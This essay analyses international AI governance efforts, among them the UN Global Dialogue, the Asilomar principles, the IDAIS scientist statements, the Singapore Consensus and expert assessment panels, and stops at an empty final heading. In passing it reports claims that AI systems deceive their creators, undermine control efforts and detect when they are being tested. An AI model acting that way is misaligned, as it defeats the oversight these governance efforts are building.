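The session had two halves, one on safety and one on interoperability. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence include interoperability and greater coherence among existing initiatives, but not incident reporting, baselines for frontier systems or any control over AI agents. Safety is not one of the four areas, and the words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in them.

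An innocent explanation is that a proposal from Costa Rica, however good, is not a convergence, and that the four areas are only the headline findings of a much longer document. But the co-chairs could have given such proposals prominence, and they chose to lead with common ground. They may have been thinking of their successors, who must get governments to agree on something in 2027 and would find that harder if the starting list were already disputed.

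### Did a wider membership change the agenda?

The 163 delegations make up about 84% of the UN's membership, compared with 28 countries at Bletchley. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* says that over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations attended, with more than 3,000 participants in total. EJIL: Talk! gives a total of more than 4,200. Just after the meeting, the co-chairs gave a figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Some of these figures may count registrations and others arrivals, but none of the accounts explains the difference.

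Many of these countries had little say in earlier discussions. Costa Rica's representative cited an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

The most important absence was the United States. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe its government as "outside of or peripheral to the Dialogue". American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to Costa Rica's representative. American companies did attend, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, spoke on the second day, according to an attendee's report in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. Far fewer governments attended the Bletchley summit, but they included the United States, which has the most influence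 over frontier AI companies.

The two meetings had very different agendas. The first roundtable at Bletchley was on risks to global safety from the misuse of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), while the first theme in Geneva was opportunities. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) presents the whole Geneva meeting as a discussion of the risks from the widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else.

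The summits in Paris and New Delhi had already turned to innovation and development before the new members joined the discussion, when hosts still issued the invitations. The summits' longer guest lists may have contributed to that shift, but so may the hosts' own aims. The link between wider membership and the focus on development is clearer in the Dialogue, because the whole UN membership negotiated its mandate and put development at its centre.

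The written submissions are better evidence because they allow comparison between groups within the same consultation. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. So the preference for safety is unlikely to be limited to rich countries, unless the Asian and African submissions differed sharply from the rest. Governments in particular seem to have wanted to talk about capacity, perhaps because they would receive the investment and training.

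"Safety" may also have meant something different to these groups than it did at Bletchley. Guterres spoke in Geneva of protecting children from manipulation and abuse, and someone who ranks safety first for that reason may have no view on losing control of AI.

### The critics and the co-chairs

In January the Center on International Cooperation (2026) warned against letting the first Dialogue become "two days of scripted national statements". It partly did, with the list of government speakers running over into the second day, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another automatic transcript. Even on the safety panel, the moderator limited each speaker to three minutes per answer.

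In the fullest criticism, Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, object that the Dialogue treated more access to AI as good in itself, without asking who profits from it or whether AI works in development projects. The co-chairs said that access alone is not enough, but they didn't ask why more access is desirable, so their remark doesn't answer this objection. Aneja and Gupta also argue that the discussion rarely identified who was responsible for the harms it covered. The summary's passage on divides supports this second point, since it describes the gaps in computing power and skills as "persistent" but names no company or government that helped to create them.

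Their complaint that the Dialogue largely neglected warfare and domestic surveillance is fair about surveillance, which the mandate did not exclude, but not about warfare, because the General Assembly had excluded military AI. Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons anyway.

Finally, they point out that the UN can't turn the Dialogue's conclusions into enforceable commitments, and that researchers documented many of these harms long ago. They want mandatory disclosures by companies and enforceable red lines. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at a follow-up meeting on 8 July also asked for red lines, and for more openness about how the organisers set the agenda. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The co-chairs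 called sustained investment "essential", but their four areas don't include an amount or a source of funding.

López defended the process, saying its openness had given the Dialogue its credibility. Tammsaar hoped it would be "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. In their summary, the two argue that no single institution can govern AI and that the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring everyone together. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. However, that is only about a third of the submissions, and all of them came from people who had already chosen to take part.

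The San Francisco comparison is much too generous, because governments there negotiated a treaty. López's argument is better. Costa Rica was not at Bletchley, but in Geneva its representative could put a detailed proposal with a deadline to a room full of governments. The Center on International Cooperation warns that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the minimum that every member will accept. This hardly mattered at the first Dialogue, which did not require participants to agree.

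### New York in 2027

That changes with the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have a little over six months to consult governments and find the "common understandings" that the resolution requires. These will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when member states may also decide whether the Dialogue continues.

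## How do scientists from rival countries agree on a statement?

Scientists at an unofficial dialogue, unlike the diplomats preparing for New York, do not need wording that their governments can accept, so a professor in Beijing and a professor in Berkeley can sign the same statement without asking a ministry. This makes agreement easier to reach, but harder to interpret, because the result depends so much on whom the organisers invited and how they turned the discussion into a text.

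### Asilomar and the 90% rule

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and business leaders to the Asilomar conference centre in California to find out whether people working on AI shared a vision for it. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff first collected opinions from existing reports and condensed them into a list of candidate principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added some and in several cases wrote rival versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everybody on every version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list. Gizmodo reports that the discussions were often contentious and that the organisers meant 90% to be a high bar.

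Requiring 90% support is a high bar for a single principle, but it guarantees little agreement on the list as a whole. Suppose that 100 people took part and ten of them rejected each principle. All 23 principles would pass, yet the 230 rejections would be enough for every participant to have rejected at least two. In general, if a share p of the participants supports each of n principles, the share who support all of them could be as low as 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that number is negative. When p is 0.9, it could be zero with as few as ten principles. The real overlap was probably much larger, since people who support one principle about AI safety tend to support others.

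People can also agree to a sentence but dislike what it implies. One principle is that researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one, but told the institute that it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists.

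In 1975 about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, had met at the same place, Asilomar, to agree on the conditions for resuming research on genetic engineering. The US National Institutes of Health turned their proposals into funding guidelines a year later. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, accept that this improved laboratory safety but object that the scientists also decided, on everyone else's behalf, which questions mattered. They argue that the invitation-only AI meeting did the same, to the benefit of industry and of people whose main concern is the distant future. Participants at a follow-up meeting 25 years after the 1975 one, including many of the original organisers, had already concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had become too polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

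Blue and Hogan's objection is strongest for the principles about values, such as the one on shared prosperity, where AI researchers have no special expertise. It is weaker for technical questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has since gathered 5,720 signatures, but people who sign online can't change the wording.

### A small group and a short text

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are designed to bring Chinese and Western scientists together. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first. In their joint statement, partly reproduced in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from Russell's Berkeley research centre, CHAI, the participants said they believe AI may pose an existential risk. They also asked for mandatory registration and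 outside audits of advanced models, and for procedures to shut down unsafe ones immediately, according to a summary of the statement by IDAIS (2023).

The scientists met at Ditchley Park near Oxford, and their statement is dated 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. They aimed partly to inform governments' talks. But British officials had planned to settle the wording of the summit's declaration almost a week earlier, so the scientists were almost certainly too late to affect it.

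Later meetings have followed a similar pattern. An organisation called the Safe AI Forum and a local partner bring together scientists and a few governance specialists, who talk for two to four days and produce a short statement in English and Chinese. There is no vote. Participants who agree with the statement sign it, and any who object can leave their names off, as governments can at an AI summit. The signatories drafted the 2026 London statement during the three-day meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement sets out twelve priorities in some detail, so the organisers probably brought at least an outline. Tsinghua calls it a declaration, although no government has endorsed it.

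The scientists usually take the result to people with more power. In Beijing they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers wrote that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this doesn't commit the officials to anything.

The groups of signatories are small and overlap a good deal. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists from about 20 signatories for the Oxford statement to just over 30 for the Venice and Shanghai statements. At least six people, including Bengio, Yao and Russell, signed all four statements up to 2025.

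### The Beijing red lines and their successors

In March 2024, the signatories in Beijing proposed red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build other systems as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and help. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence" or substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The organisers' summary adds cyberattacks and the deception of a system's own creators. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to extend it.

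The first line forbids an ability, while the one on power forbids an action, so a system that could seek power but never did would comply. The organisers' summary is stricter and describes a ban on developing systems that *can* seek power. A ban on an action is harder to check. A tester can look for an ability by asking the system to use it, but to show that a system never acts in some way, the tester would have to watch it in every situation that matters. The words "unduly" and "substantially" also leave the exact limits unclear.

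Six months later, in Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement. They wanted developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Countries could put pressure on one another, for example by giving market access only to those that met global standards. The signatories also asked for emergency agreements between countries and for money to research how to verify safety claims.

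Futurism complained that the Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, made plenty of recommendations but was vague about what the risks were and how they would arise. That is fair if the text is read alone, though it refers to the Beijing red lines, which supply some of the missing detail. Another weakness is its claim that "experts agree" AI systems matching or surpassing human intelligence are likely in the coming decades. Most experts may well think so, but about 30 signatures from an invited group can't establish it.

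The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception. In Beijing, deception had been on a list of things to prevent. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. They asked for red lines that other countries could verify, an international body to coordinate the checks, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that people called the result the "Shanghai Consensus". It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials.

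The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that, on current trends, criminals and other non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put this in a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

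The London statement doesn't use the phrase "red line", and it mentions loss of control only once, near the end, as a future risk. Perhaps the scientists thought cyberattacks were more urgent that spring. The subject also suits a dialogue between rivals, because terrorists and criminals threaten both the US and China, and neither government has to admit that its own companies may lose control of the AI they build.

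The English original and the official Chinese translation differ slightly. In the English, the scientists recommend that states "commit to prevention efforts". In the Chinese, states should commit to preventing the threats *together*, which asks more of them. The English text ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese footnote defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a government's authorisation, while the English one includes criminal groups whether or not a government has hired them. The difference in numbers is probably a translation error. But diplomats would have argued over each of these differences, and if states ever negotiated from this text, the definition would decide whether it covered hackers paid by a government.

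### How Singapore makes a longer text

A statement of two or three pages can leave out anything the group disputes. The Singapore Consensus covers the whole field of technical AI safety research, and its organisers used a slower procedure.

In 2025 a planning committee of eight academics produced a consultation draft, drawing on research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and a dozen or so other agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Britain's AI safety institute (Song, Xue and colleagues, *Singapore Consensus*, 2025). So frontier AI companies had influenced the draft before anyone met. The committee sent it to all the participants, revised it over several rounds of written comments, and discussed it with them in Singapore on 26 April.

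Casper and Mindermann wrote the second edition with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. It began as an update of the first. The draft went to a steering committee of 14 and to every participant. The organisers again revised it in several rounds, with a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, and published it in July. The committee members (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describe the aim as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

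| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Policy research | Excluded | Excluded |
| Other output | None | A companion report on managing the risks of AI agents |

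Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm could be. Development covers methods for making a system safe before release, and control covers monitoring and intervening afterwards. Societal resilience means preparing hospitals, banks and other institutions for the failures that these safeguards don't prevent. In 2025 it was one topic within control. The organisers later made it a separate area because a year of growing misuse had convinced them that prevention would not be enough.

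Both editions deal mainly with general-purpose AI, so they don't cover self-driving cars. They also exclude research on AI policy, and leaving it out makes it easier for people from rival countries to agree. A Chinese and an American researcher can both want better methods for detecting deception in AI models, even if they disagree about whether the law should require companies to use them.

The 2026 edition addresses policy, although its scope excludes research on which policies work. It opens with a note for funders and governments that sorts the research priorities into seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to child safety. In the executive summary, the committee's members give policy advice, arguing that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" and that the leaders of the AI powers should agree to share information.

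### What rivals can afford to share

The organisers' main argument for cooperation is that competitors have "areas of mutual interest". Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but share safety information, because any crash makes people less confident in flying. Similarly, AI companies or countries might share risk thresholds, ways of testing for danger and ways of checking that others keep their promises. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University and a member of both committees, made a similar comparison with nuclear power, telling Euronews (2025) that governments do not want nuclear accidents in rival countries.

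The comparison works best for research that helps only with safety. A filter that removes abuse images from training data gives nobody a military advantage. But the 2026 priorities also include harder tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a developer could use a good test to train an AI that is better at them. A government that thinks it leads in cyber operations may not want its rival to have the test.

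A change in the definition between the editions partly addresses this worry. In 2025 Song and colleagues defined areas of mutual interest as research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. The 2026 edition defines them as research and information on which developers run "minimal downside risks in collaborating", and its executive summary makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. A company can accept the 2026 definition without believing that it gains from sharing.

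### Whose consensus is it?

The account of the 2026 process does not explain how the invitees were chosen. The contributors are a mixed group, including staff of Alibaba and ByteDance as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. However, no contributor to either edition is listed with a US federal agency, so the range of American contributors comes from companies, universities and campaign groups.

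The committee is a narrower group. All eight members from 2025 stayed on, and the six newcomers included Yao and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All four founders of the International Dialogues are on it, and at least eight of the 14 members had signed one of the dialogues' statements. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute behind Asilomar, is a member too. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which supplied much of the first draft's material. Because of this overlap, similar conclusions from the dialogues and the Singapore meetings are not independent confirmation of each other. The overlap is not improper, and it is to be expected in a field with few senior people.

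Everyone listed under a statement from the International Dialogues signed it. The Singapore editions instead list the people who took part and gave feedback, so being listed doesn't prove that someone accepts every priority. The organisers describe rounds of revision but don't mention a vote, a minimum level of support or a way to register an objection. They also don't explain who judged whether a point had "broad consensus" or what happened to points that fell short.

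The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the UN, handles disagreement more openly. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the panel's authors try to reach agreement through argument rather than by voting. When they can't agree, they use fixed terms tied to numerical likelihoods and may set out alternative interpretations. The reports also include comments from dissenting authors and reviewers.

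### Why research priorities are easier than risks

Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. They cannot agree on an honest statement about the size of the risk, but both can support better tests for it because each expects the results to prove them right. Bommasani argues more generally that experts who disagree about which AI risks matter most can still agree on the need for better measurement.

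The red lines are a good example. In Beijing, the scientists wanted to forbid certain abilities and behaviour outright. The 2026 Singapore edition, whose committee included several of the same people, lists "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" as a priority for research on loss of control. A researcher who doubts that any red line is needed yet can support that research, but would need much more persuading to support the campaign for governments to agree on red lines.

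This kind of agreement is easy partly because participants can support one research priority without giving up another. The note on the seven policy areas doesn't rank them or suggest how to divide a fixed budget. If the organisers had asked participants to take money from child safety to pay for research on loss of control, or the reverse, they would have learned more about what participants really thought and probably found less consensus.

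The Singapore text makes some strong claims about risk. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that a major biological attack with the help of AI "may be possible within months or years". The International Dialogues have gone further. So scientists from rival countries can agree about risk, at least when the group is small and its members were mostly worried already. Nobody has asked 100 people with more varied opinions to sign the Beijing or Shanghai statement, so it is unknown whether they would.

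### Should NeurIPS do it instead?

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, argues that no real mechanism exists for forming scientific consensus on AI policy, and that NeurIPS should become one. NeurIPS is the biggest gathering of AI researchers, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. He says the process must be legitimate, meaning that the participants are experts and that other experts can easily join. It must also be credible, so that policymakers can trust that the result reflects evidence and not outside pressure.

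He proposes three cheap trials: a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to settle disputes, and public debates with audience surveys before and after. He would start with narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models regulators should trust and how to decide which models a law should cover. Under the Biden administration's executive order, coverage depended on the amount of computing power used to train a model, but researchers disagree about whether that is a good guide to risk.

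His claim that nothing of the sort exists is too strong, and he discusses neither the International Dialogues nor the Singapore meetings. But both fall short of his own standards. Experts can't easily join the dialogues without an invitation, and the Singapore text excludes policy research, the subject he cares about. He also warns that several parallel consensus efforts may divide the field, and a NeurIPS process would add another.

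Bommasani admits that the AI industry pays for much of NeurIPS, sends many of its attendees and has people in its leadership. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a conference can't replace its sponsors as easily as an editor can replace a reviewer who has a conflict. Many researchers also think NeurIPS should stay out of policy. Others think the field is too divided to reach consensus, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others expect it to be an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and reached consensus only after sustained effort.

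The climate comparison also partly weakens his case. He acknowledges criticism that the IPCC, in seeking consensus, favoured expected outcomes, on which its authors could agree, and played down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a NeurIPS consensus might be least useful on the subject that scientists met to discuss at Ditchley Park and in Beijing.

NeurIPS's size doesn't make it a meeting of rivals either. Bommasani notes that visa problems keep some people away, though he thinks online participation could help, and he doesn't discuss how Chinese and American researchers would agree on a text. The surveys are the best part of his plan. They would show how many people disagree and about what, and the organisers in Singapore could run similar surveys at their next meeting without waiting for NeurIPS.

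## How do expert panels write assessments for governments?

Two other groups of experts work under a mandate from governments. The states at the Bletchley summit launched the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Governments helped to choose many of the people involved, but neither group needs government approval for what it publishes. The UN's climate panel, the usual model for such work, needs that approval for its summaries.

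### The International AI Safety Report

Britain, as host of the summit, commissioned Bengio to produce the report. The UK government (2025) gave him a secretariat in its AI Safety Institute and agreed with the other countries to keep providing one until the report has a long-term international home. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, supplies the rest of the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

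More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, which Bengio and colleagues say went through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then put the chapters together and sent the whole draft to the advisory panel of government nominees, a set of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers accepted comments "where appropriate", so they decided which changes to make. The nominees agreed to the UK government's procedures for the first report, which give the chair "final decision-making authority".

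*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists nominees from government, universities and industry for its first edition. France nominated its national coordinator for AI, the United States nominated a Department of Commerce official, Brazil and South Korea nominated professors, and Japan nominated someone from Sony. A UK government notice about the advisory panel, also titled *International AI Safety Report*, says members will share and promote the findings in their own countries.

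Companies can comment on an assessment of their own products. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 and 2026 editions, and OpenAI reviewed only the 2026 edition. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 2025 reviewers, and it is not on the 2026 list.

The writers present much of their disagreement as a range. In 2026, for example, they considered it plausible that AI progress would slow or level off by 2030, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. In 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but didn't say who held which view. A range like this is honest, but a minister can't tell from it whether nearly all the experts expect the same outcome or whether they split evenly. The experts' views differ a great deal. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who think advanced AI could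 cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

### The United States leaves the list

Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone for the 2025 edition. The countries were the 28 from Bletchley plus Mexico and New Zealand. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues count the same three organisations and 29 countries, all of the earlier group except the United States.

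Bengio has said that the American government commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether the government objected to the content or was just pulling back from international agreements, several of which it left around that time. It did endorse the New Delhi Declaration later that month.

The refusal could not delay publication, because the chair does not need any government's approval. But it may make the findings easier to ignore in the country where most leading AI companies are based.

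A government that nominates an expert has only chosen one reader of the draft, although the press often describes the nominating countries as backers of the report.

### Forty experts for the UN

According to the United Nations, the idea for a UN panel came from a temporary advisory body that the secretary-general, António Guterres, convened in 2023. In a resolution of August 2025, the UN General Assembly (2025) set the panel's size at 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue, which the same resolution created, may deal with military AI.

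More than 2,600 people were candidates. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. On 4 February 2026, Guterres announced the 40 people he was proposing, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one.

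The General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The states in favour made up about 61% of the UN's 193 members, and 72 members did not record a position.

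The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer also quotes an American diplomat who complained about the "nontransparent" selection and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The complaint about selection has some merit, because UN officials cut 2,600 candidates to 40 and governments could then vote only on the list as a whole. The complaint about authority is weaker, because the panel assesses research and cannot regulate.

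Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The panel has rules to protect its independence. Its members are UN "experts on mission", a legal status that required them to promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government. According to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, they must also disclose conflicts of interest and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The staff who help draft the panel's work answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administration.

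These rules protect members better from instructions than from divided loyalties. Some members come from companies and governments, as Minkara notes on behalf of the UN's information centre in Washington, and they may avoid embarrassing their employers without being told to.

### A report in three months

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva Dialogue. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). By comparison, Bengio's advisers on the Safety Report started planning the 2026 edition a year before it came out.

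The UN text shows signs of haste. Its reference list includes the Safety Report twice and the same OECD volume on schools three times. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Britain asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. In describing how they wrote the preliminary report, the members give the number of meetings but don't explain how they settled disagreements. Under the disclaimer, members don't have to endorse every point.

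The panel is clearer about gaps in the evidence. Its members list subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will make whole economies more productive and how far it raises the risk that someone will deliberately cause a pandemic. They also compare conflicting studies. In the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, while a Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The members infer that national institutions matter, though differences in the studies' methods could also explain at least part of the contrast.

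Neither panel is supposed to recommend policies, but recommendations are hard to avoid. The UN panel's members write that companies, governments and scientists need a more sustained dialogue, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for hosting it. This is close to policy advice, and it favours the organisation that appointed them.

The next annual report is due for the New York Dialogue in May 2027. Between annual reports the panel can publish thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on single subjects. Its members have suggested briefs on child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work, and perhaps later on courts or financial markets. They also say they are ready to take on new tasks that member states set, so governments can influence what the panel studies but don't control what it concludes. The Safety Report had a similar arrangement, with two short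 updates between its first and second editions.

### What the climate panel does differently

When the UK government announced the principles for the Safety Report, it wrote that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, the climate panel, had inspired them, but it left out the IPCC's most unusual practice.

IPCC scientists spend years writing long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then meet to approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject a change that contradicts their chapters, so governments can soften or delete a finding but can't replace it with a false one. Governments accept the long chapters without negotiating each line.

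This process gives governments a sense of ownership of the summary. A government that has argued over every sentence can't easily dismiss it as somebody else's opinion at the next climate negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment argued similarly in 2024 that a shared, science-based picture of the problems AI poses is an important first step towards acting together.

Getting governments to approve the text takes time and often makes it less clear. The IPCC's sixth round of assessments ran from 2015 to 2023, and the last approval session, in Interlaken, Switzerland, finished two days late. After the 2014 session in Berlin, the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had removed about three-quarters of the summary's text on it. He said they had objected to anything that made one of them uncomfortable.

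| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | They nominate advisers, not writers | The General Assembly votes on a list of members | They nominate candidates to be authors |
| Governments' part in the text | Their nominees comment on a draft | None | They approve every line |
| Last word | The chair | The 40 members | Governments, but authors can reject errors |
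| How readers learn of disagreement | Ranges and scenarios | A list of evidence gaps and a general disclaimer | Fixed terms for confidence and likelihood |
| Time taken | About a year | Three months for the preliminary report | Several years for each round |

The IPCC's method would currently work badly for AI. The United States objected to the UN panel's existence, and under a consensus rule it could have blocked any line of the report. If it had stayed away instead, the report would have been approved without the government whose support mattered most. An assessment that took seven years would also describe AI systems that were no longer in use.

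The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the wording of the panel's reports if two-thirds of its members agreed. The council would approve the final text by the same majority if it could not reach consensus. No single government could then block a report, but a large enough coalition could still weaken a finding that the scientists thought was correct. The UN did not adopt this idea, and the panel's members had full discretion over what they published.

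Both AI panels therefore chose speed and freedom over having governments agree to their findings. That seems reasonable while the subject changes every few months, but it also lets a government ignore the findings without contradicting anything it has agreed to.

### The evidence dilemma

Both panels say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Bengio and colleagues write that a government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive data.

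The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more emphasis on the risk of waiting. On its web page about its *Preliminary Report*, the panel mentions only the danger that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The *Preliminary Report* itself acknowledges that a government acting now would have too little scientific grounding, but it says less about the damage a bad rule could do.

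The first Safety Report ran into this problem before it was published. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and the report came out the following month. In between, OpenAI published test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than any earlier model's in programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the team finished writing. He admitted that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach. Governments had the test scores but no evidence about harm, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 would perform on real work.

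The delay is partly due to limited access to evidence. The UN panel's members point out that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel's members want independent testing like that in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries.

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cost 100 if nobody prepared for it. Precautions cost 5 and always work. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If the danger is real, the government pays 5 when the evidence arrives in time and 100 when it doesn't.

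- If evidence of a real danger arrives in time nine times out of ten, waiting costs 0.1 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) = 1.45 on average, so the government should wait.
- If it arrives in time only once in five, waiting costs 0.1 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 100) = 8.1, so it should act now.

Two people who agree on how likely and how severe a danger is can still disagree about what to do if one expects a clear warning and the other doesn't.

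A critic could object that this reasoning would justify almost any restriction, since anyone can claim that the evidence will come too late. The answer depends partly on which mistakes people can undo. A developer cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download. A reporting rule is easier to undo because a parliament can repeal it, though companies and regulators may by then have reasons to keep it. The dilemma is therefore a better argument for cheap, reversible measures, such as reporting and testing, than for broad bans.

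Governments and companies can also decide in advance what they will do if a test reveals a particular ability. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlights these "if-then" commitments in his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report. The commitments let people agree on a response even if they disagree about whether they will ever need it. But they depend on reliable tests, and both panels warn that some AI models can now detect when they are in a test.

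### One chair, two panels

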